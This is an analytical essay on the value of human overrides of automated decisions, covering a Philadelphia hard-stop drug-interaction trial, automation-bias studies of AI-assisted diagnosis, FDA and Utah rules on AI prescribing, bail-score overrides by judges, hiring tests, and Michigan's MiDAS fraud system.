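The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, the order went through as usual and a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. In the other group, the software blocked the order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes two ways past the block. The prescriber could phone the pharmacy, or could enter that the antibiotic was to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia. Clinicians used the second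 route only seven times, but because it existed, the researchers called the design a "nearly" hard stop.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Prescribers responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group. In the control group, where the researchers recorded when an alert would have appeared, prescribers did not reorder in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). The reordering rate was about half as high in the blocked group (42.8% versus 86.5%). Strom and Schinnar write that blocked clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds, which makes the effect sound larger than it was.

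The ten-minute measure is also a poor guide to what happened to patients, in two ways that make the block look better. Suppose a prescriber is blocked, means to phone the pharmacy, gets called to another patient and forgets. The patient goes without the drug for three days, yet this counts as a desired response. In the control group, if a pharmacist phoned after half an hour and got the prescription changed, the change would come too late to count.

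Desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Perhaps clinicians learned the quickest way past the block. Hard stops, like warnings, may become less effective as clinicians get used to them.

### Were the four patients harmed?

The university's ethics board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it seemed so obvious that the block would help and the control group would go without it. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended effects every month. In February 2007 it stopped the trial, about three weeks before the planned end, because of four patients in the blocked group:

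- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One waited a day for warfarin.
- One waited three days for warfarin.

Published accounts conflict on whether the four patients were harmed. Penn Medicine said none were, but Fierce Healthcare quotes Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people". The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, lists "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping.

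The researchers' own account of the evidence supports Penn Medicine. Strom and Schinnar report that the four patients' electronic records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Missing treatment they needed still put the patients at risk, and the board was right to stop the trial because it had no reason to expect that the next patient would also avoid injury.

In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom says the delays happened because prescribers got distracted and never made the call. In the terms used for aircraft, they noticed the block and had instructions for getting past it, but did not do so in time. Many were junior doctors on busy wards, for whom even a phone call could be hard to fit in.

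The wording of the alert may have contributed. Its instruction for anyone with an urgent need for the antibiotic was to contact the pharmacy. Its only instruction for anyone ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic was to stop the antibiotic. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs had to work out that the pharmacy could help with warfarin too. Warfarin was the drug in 78 of the 83 reorders in the blocked group, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, so this was probably the more common situation.

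The two designs also fail differently when nobody follows up. If the pharmacist forgets to phone, the patient gets both drugs and may bleed, whereas if a blocked prescriber forgets to phone, the patient goes without one of them. Which outcome is worse depends on the patient, and the software lacked the information to judge that.

### Did the block do more good than harm?

The trial measured delays but not the bleeding that the block may have prevented, so it cannot show whether the block did more good than harm. It included 1,981 clinicians, but only 55 in the blocked group triggered an alert. Their 194 alerts involved just 52 patients, so some patients must have accounted for several alerts each.

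Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. If the 43.7-point difference in desired responses applied equally to patients, the block kept about 23 of the 52 patients from taking the two drugs together. It delayed treatment for 4, or about one delay for every six patients kept off the combination. On that basis, the block was worthwhile if a delay was less than about six times as harmful as taking the combination.

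The threshold of six probably favors the block too much, because the ten-minute measure makes the block look better than it is. The threshold is also very uncertain, because with 4 delays among 52 patients, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The threshold would be about twenty at the lowest rate and a little over two at the highest.

David Bates, a patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the trial, thought that delaying the antibiotic was the greater risk for patients who needed it to treat a serious infection. His view supports stopping the trial but does not settle the comparison, because a delay could be worse than the combination but less than six times as bad. To settle it, researchers would need to follow enough patients to count bleeds, clots and untreated infections in both groups. If the combination caused a serious bleed in one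 patient in 50, sparing 23 patients would prevent about half a bleed on average, far too few to detect.

The problem extends well beyond this trial. AHRQ found that studies of prescribing software generally measured its benefits and harms in different places, so nobody could calculate the net effect. The harms are also easier to miss, because a bleed leads to tests and treatment, whereas a dose that nobody gave may leave no trace in the record except a missing order. Without the monthly checks, the trial would probably have looked like a clear success.

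### Hard stops against soft stops

The Philadelphia trial compared a hard stop with a phone call from a pharmacist, not with a soft stop, although AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the control as "a less stringent warning". A phone call may work better or worse than a message on a screen.

The best source for a direct comparison is a review of 32 studies by Powers and colleagues at Yale, described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, with no difference between them.

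The three-out-of-four result is less decisive than it sounds because none of the four studies compared injuries to patients. The only one that looked at an effect on the delivery of care found that a hard stop saved more money than a soft stop by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The review therefore shows that hard stops change what clinicians do more than soft stops do, but not whether they make patients safer.

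According to TechTarget, three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that clinicians disliked the hard stops and worked around them. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before finishing a note, they stopped using that type of note. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. When a hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, many clinicians completed it in the fastest way they could, even if that left contradictory information in the record.

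The rule does not account for false entries that clinicians make to get past a hard stop. The next doctor and the software's other checks may rely on those entries, whereas dismissing a soft stop leaves an accurate record that the clinician dismissed it. A hard stop that people can cheat may therefore be worse than a soft stop, even if the hospital's figures show nearly perfect compliance.

Overridable alerts can also work for some drug interactions. In a 2006 study, *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs*, orders for interacting drugs fell 15% after such alerts were introduced, from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients. The study had no randomised control group, so some of that fall may have other causes.

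A later randomised trial showed clinicians fewer alerts instead of making alerts harder to override. In nine intensive care units, software alerted them only to drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients. According to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. The change was much smaller than in Philadelphia, but this trial measured the drugs patients received rather than what prescribers did within ten minutes. Clinicians could also still prescribe both drugs when a patient needed them.

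### Which orders suit a hard stop

Strom thinks hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, and gives prescribing isotretinoin to a pregnant patient as an example of when to use one. Isotretinoin treats severe acne and can cause serious birth defects. If the record wrongly lists the patient as pregnant, the block delays acne treatment until someone corrects the record. That delay is much less harmful than a serious birth defect, so the block is worthwhile even if the record is often wrong.

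The interaction between the Philadelphia pair is also real and can be deadly, but a patient may have a good reason to take both drugs, and waiting can be dangerous too. The severity of the interaction determines B, not H, so a hospital that chooses its hard stops from a list of the most dangerous interactions leaves H out of the decision.

Applying the rule to the orders discussed here gives the following designs, though nobody has tested all of them in trials.

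| Order | What a wrong block could do | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin during pregnancy | Delay acne treatment | Hard stop |
| A laboratory test repeated too soon | Delay a result | Hard stop, except for urgent tests |
| A drug the record lists as an allergy | Deny the patient the best drug because of an old or mistaken entry | Soft stop, for serious reactions only |
| A full dose despite poor kidney function | Leave the patient with too little of the drug | Pre-filled lower dose that the prescriber can change |
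| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Leave an infection untreated or let a clot form | Let the first doses through while a pharmacist reviews the order |

The last design would let treatment start and give a pharmacist until the next day to approve the combination, lower the warfarin dose or suggest another antibiotic. This could work because the interaction usually takes days to make warfarin dangerously strong, whereas a serious infection may need treatment within hours. If the pharmacist forgot, treatment could continue while the order went to a colleague. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals returned to a similar system, in which a pharmacist phones the prescriber whenever someone orders both drugs. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received the combination, some of them for good reason.

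Even when a hard stop is well chosen, someone needs to look for orders it has wrongly blocked. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to improve care. The Philadelphia block delayed treatment even though it worked as designed. A hospital could catch many such delays by sending the pharmacy a list of blocked orders that nobody has replaced or cancelled within an hour. A pharmacist could then phone the prescriber instead of waiting for a call.

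## AI diagnosis that doctors are free to reject

Clinicians override most drug alerts, including many that are right. With AI diagnosis, the greater worry is that doctors will accept wrong suggestions they are free to reject. Advice fails safely only if the doctor recognises the error, which is harder when the advice is usually right and confidently worded. Several research teams have measured this effect by deliberately giving doctors bad advice.

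### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

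| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

We can read m and c from this table. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was right had rejected good advice, so m was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced one. If we count only overrides that arrived at the right rating, c was 20% for the inexperienced group and 46% for the very experienced one. The inexperienced radiologists therefore corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they rejected right ones.

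If these percentages hold for the 40 test images, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced group scored about 71%, so even they gained almost nothing from being free to disagree.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI's error rate was far higher than in real systems and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment also had no readings without a suggestion, so it could only compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones. Part of that difference exists because right suggestions helped the radiologists, so wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by less than the table implies.

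*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but this is better evidence that wrong advice does harm and that experience can protect against it.

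The rule also leaves out errors in which the software makes no suggestion, because doctors then have nothing to reject. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 breast examinations with and without AI markings. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had selected many cases where the AI failed, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens.

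A human adviser may not be any safer. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Chatbots with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested whether knowing how AI fails helps doctors resist it. Their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

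Half the physicians had access to the chatbot's six unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of them. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

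The average understates the effect of a single error, because half the cases in the second group had none. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, each planted error lowered the score on that case by about 28 points. As with the mammograms, though, this compares wrong advice with right advice. The trial also included no untrained physicians, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

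The same group then tried to raise c. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The light showed the average accuracy rating given by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

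In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, people over-relied on an assistant that displayed a confidence score. A rating from other models is a more independent check, and it shows a busy doctor which cases to look at again. It may work less well outside a trial, because the researchers planted these errors. Other models may share the mistakes a chatbot makes on its own, and the light would then stay green despite the error.

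### Mistakes that doctors share with the AI

Doctors and AI can also reach the same wrong diagnosis independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the physician couldn't see its output.

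The assistant helped overall. After adjustment, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see the suggestion and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Much of the apparent deference to the AI may therefore be physicians making the same mistake on their own.

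The adjusted difference between the visible and hidden suggestions was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes both no over-reliance and a great deal of it.

A comparison that the study did not plan is more worrying. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis was right in 14 of the 47 consultations where the suggestion was hidden (30%), but in only 6 of the 51 where it was visible (12%). We get these counts by subtracting the right diagnoses that matched the AI's suggestion from all the right first diagnoses. The numbers are small and unadjusted, but they suggest that seeing a wrong suggestion can lead physicians away from a right diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

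At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, although the authors have published their data for others to check. The physicians could not look anything up in either condition, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic.

### When the AI does better alone

Patients can lose as much when correct advice has no effect on doctors as when doctors accept wrong advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six difficult cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources and GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

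The whole gap should not be attributed to mistaken overrides. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it the full case and a prompt they had refined. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before. Some of them may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%. The model's score also comes from only three attempts at the same six cases.

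Newer systems have a larger lead. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), on the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials were right on 22% of the hard cases.

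Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with physicians who worked without it, so the study doesn't show what a physician would do with the AI's advice. The best general evidence on that is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

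A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, a doctor's veto tends to lose value as AI improves. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate current models, and most were not about medicine, so its average is not a reliable forecast for a particular clinic.

### What the right to overrule is worth

Out of 100 of Microsoft's very hard cases, the AI diagnoses 83 correctly and a physician 36. Even if the physician were right on all 17 cases that the AI gets wrong, the AI would be right on 64 that the physician gets wrong. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis would then lose nearly four right answers for each error they avoided. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would lose almost nine.

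The rule also gives reason to doubt that the veto is worth keeping. At 83% accuracy, the AI is right about 4.9 times as often as it is wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the veto is worth keeping only if physicians overrule wrong answers at a rate at least 4.9 times their rate for right ones. The ratio for the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment was about 2.6, though on a different task.

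But the harm of a wrong answer depends on what it leads to. If the AI's suggestion leads to a blood test, a mistake wastes a little money and time. If it leads to chemotherapy, a mistake might do ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. The required ratio then drops to about 0.5, which even the inexperienced radiologists exceeded. A hospital could therefore let an AI add a safe test or request a second opinion without a doctor's agreement, but require that agreement before anyone starts a dangerous treatment or cancels a test.

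In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to recall. Sánchez reports that among 105,934 women, screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. The trial has not shown whether screening with the AI reduces deaths.

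Some systems already make a limited decision with no specialist involved. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, also in Sánchez's review, one such system detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. A false alarm usually means an unnecessary eye appointment, but a missed case is more serious, so regular screening is still important.

Doctors also need a fair chance to use their veto. Sánchez notes that a doctor may face a negligence claim for following a wrong recommendation, and possibly also for rejecting a right one, which could deter doctors from using the veto. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately before the AI wrote a synthesis. This makes disagreements visible that might never arise if the doctor read the AI's answer first.

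### What simulated cases leave out

Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, points out that Microsoft's physicians worked alone, although patients with such difficult conditions would normally see specialists or a team. The AI's 83% against the physicians' 36% is therefore evidence that it beat a generalist working alone, but not that it would beat a hospital. The comparison is still relevant to whether patients get referred, because many see a lone generalist first.

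Published cases also have an established answer, and journals choose them because they are unusual. Most people in a family doctor's waiting room have something common or nothing serious. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and an AI detects 83% of cases but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. About 24 of every 25 patients it flags would not have the disease, so even an AI that does very well on rare cases can lead doctors to test many people who don't have it.

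A written case leaves out much of what a doctor notices in the room, such as how ill the patient looks. *Science* published another study in 2026 in which a model outperformed physicians. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the researchers noted that clinical decisions also depend on bedside assessment and interpreting images, and called for trials with real patients. A doctor's veto is most clearly justified when the doctor has information like this that the AI lacks.

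These simulations also don't measure whether patients get better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about MAI-DxO, which Microsoft plans to study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A correct diagnosis helps patients only if it arrives in time and changes their treatment. An error may do no harm if the next test corrects it.

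Simulations distort the evidence on automation bias too. Researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of the test cases, far more than doctors would meet in practice. With rarer errors, fewer patients would receive bad advice, but doctors might also check less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs of this. The researchers could not tell from physicians' notes who had used the chatbot's material, which suggests that the physicians did not copy it wholesale but does not show whether they caught its mistakes.

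Doctors who use AI for months or years may also lose the skill they need to overrule it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients may explain the drop.

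### The American rule on reviewable software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean that the maker needs its permission to sell it. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
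- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

An AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, and one that advises patients directly fails the third. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses to doctors from written notes might meet all four. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, made this easier. The 2022 version generally required a list of options, partly because a single recommendation might encourage automation bias. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

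The law treats advice as safer when a doctor can check the reasoning behind it, which in the rule's terms assumes that an explanation raises c. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no help. The rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: on its own, at the top of a list of five, or with step-by-step reasoning.

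Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when it appeared alone and 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. A list of options can evidently encourage automation bias instead of preventing it, which weakens the argument for the FDA's older preference.

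Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were still the most accurate, 12.2 points above those with no help. But GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

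A doctor also cannot tell how often a system is wrong by reviewing one recommendation. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. A doctor who saw a few alerts a week had little chance of working out these error rates. The FDA could ask makers to measure how often doctors catch the software's errors, as well as to give doctors the means to catch them.

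### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, an AI service run by the company Doctronic has been able to renew some prescriptions in Utah without a doctor approving each one. State and federal law do not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

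Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the service works. A patient confirms that they live in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and cholesterol. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the service sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works alone and calls a clinician only when its rules require it.

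The AI can renew a prescription without a doctor's consent, though the patient still has to agree. Without this option, someone who has no doctor nearby or cannot take time off work may run out of a medicine they need. Renewing a prescription is also a much narrower task than diagnosis. The main risk is that something has changed since the earlier prescription. For example, the patient's kidneys may have deteriorated, making a previously safe dose too high. A doctor might order a blood test before renewing the prescription, but the AI may miss that one is due.

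Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. These are the company's own figures, and automation bias could have raised the agreement if the doctors saw the AI's decision before making theirs. Data that journalists obtained from the state show 2,317 requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Even if none of 600 renewals had caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 200.

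The small numbers also mean the pilot has barely tested the AI without supervision. A group of medicines needs 1,250 requests to get through both stages of review, so at most one group could have done so by September. Nearly all the results come from when doctors were still checking the AI's work, before or after it took effect.

Utah could learn more by having doctors decide on a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer, and by continuing this after the first 1,250. Someone would also need to follow up with the patients, because a harmful renewal may look like any other until the patient falls ill.

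## Scores about people: bail, benefit fraud and insurance

Courts, employers, benefits agencies and insurers all use software that scores or classifies people, and many of its errors stay hidden. For example, a judge who jails a defendant against the software's advice never finds out which of them was right, because someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis, by contrast, may find out from later tests.

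### Judges who overrule a bail score

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system used each defendant's age, record and charges to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The system recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

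The judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report that also included information the score didn't use, such as the defendant's address and a court officer's notes. Most hearings took less than five minutes.

A judge's overrides may reflect how well she predicts who will cause trouble, or just a wish to jail fewer people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. In this comparison, a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do exactly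 as well as the algorithm.

By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but that figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

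The better judges did not override less often. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although former police officers were 25 points less likely to be among them. Both groups treated the information behind the score in much the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used everything else:

- The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well.
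- They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors in the officer's notes, which do predict it.
- They set cash bail more often, whereas the better judges more often ordered supervision or drug treatment.
- After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. The better judges barely changed.

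In a survey, the weaker judges also gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and money. These contrasts are only suggestive, because the "better" group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

A court might therefore want to let only its better judges override, but it would have trouble identifying them. Performance does persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's results in the first and second halves of their cases, after adjusting for noise. But Angelova and colleagues consider most individual estimates too imprecise to grade a particular judge.

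### Estimating what would have happened

Researchers know how released defendants behaved but not how jailed ones would have behaved. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the jailed defendants might have behaved badly if released, so the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

Within a given shift, the city's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose the judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and the judges who release 90% see it in 13%. A straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released, including the people who went to jail. Angelova and colleagues repeated this estimate for groups below different risk scores to work out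 how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the rest, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The same estimates raise doubts about jailing people on anyone's prediction. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13.2 people, missed court or were arrested again. If judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 would have done so. These figures suggest that the jailed defendants would have behaved better than those released, and that the court jailed 17 people to prevent 1.5 cases of misconduct, although sampling error means the number prevented could be anywhere from zero to about 3.5.

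The study's cost estimates work out at roughly $30,000 in lost earnings and benefits for each extra person jailed, and $9,300 for each case of misconduct. By these estimates, jail would cost more than it saved even for someone certain to miss court or be arrested. The $9,300 is deliberately low because it uses the cheapest version of each kind of offence, such as an assault rather than a murder. Even so, it suggests that a court should treat recommendations to release differently from recommendations to detain. The court could require a second judge's agreement before jailing someone whom the algorithm recommends releasing, at least when the charge is not violent, but leave recommendations to detain as advice. About 71% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released anyway neither missed court nor were arrested again, so enforcing recommendations to detain would jail many people who would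 have done neither if released.

A recommendation can also influence a judge without improving the judge's predictions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, probably because a judge who followed the advice gets less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. Elections seem to make judges more likely to follow recommendations to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election did so much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

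### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face the same problem of missing outcomes, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The typical worker left after 99 days, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

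The researchers then counted how often each manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. To get an exception rate, they divided this count by the largest number of such exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time.

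Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, so their length of stay could be compared more directly with that of the people chosen ahead of them. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the red applicants chosen ahead of them, green applicants stayed 14% longer and yellow applicants 12% longer. Where the firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output, which suggests they were not giving up length of stay for faster workers.

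The data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. It may not hold for skilled work or teams, where a manager can judge things that a questionnaire misses.

The study shows that managers who make many exceptions do worse than managers who make few, but it does not show that the best number is zero. A firm could cap exceptions instead of banning them, which would push managers to save them for the applicants they feel surest about. If managers know when their own judgement is good, a cap would lower m, the rate at which they reject right recommendations, more than c, the rate at which they reject wrong ones.

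### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. One of the contractors had recommended automation partly because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which staff saw as too harsh. In the terms of the rule, the contractor thought staff were making m high and wanted to take the decision away from them.

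MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules. A federal judge set out the steps in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*:

1. The software compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported for each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks.
2. If someone seemed to have been paid in a week when they claimed benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits.
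3. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. Anyone who missed the deadline was guilty of fraud by default.
4. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud, including "I needed the money", even if the person had denied giving false information on purpose.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty, usually of four times the amount if it was $500 or more, and interest of 1% a month. If the person did not pay, it took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

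Spreading wages over a quarter could make an honest claim look fraudulent. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500. MiDAS spreads that evenly over the 13 weeks, at $500 each, so the person appears to have worked throughout and hidden it.

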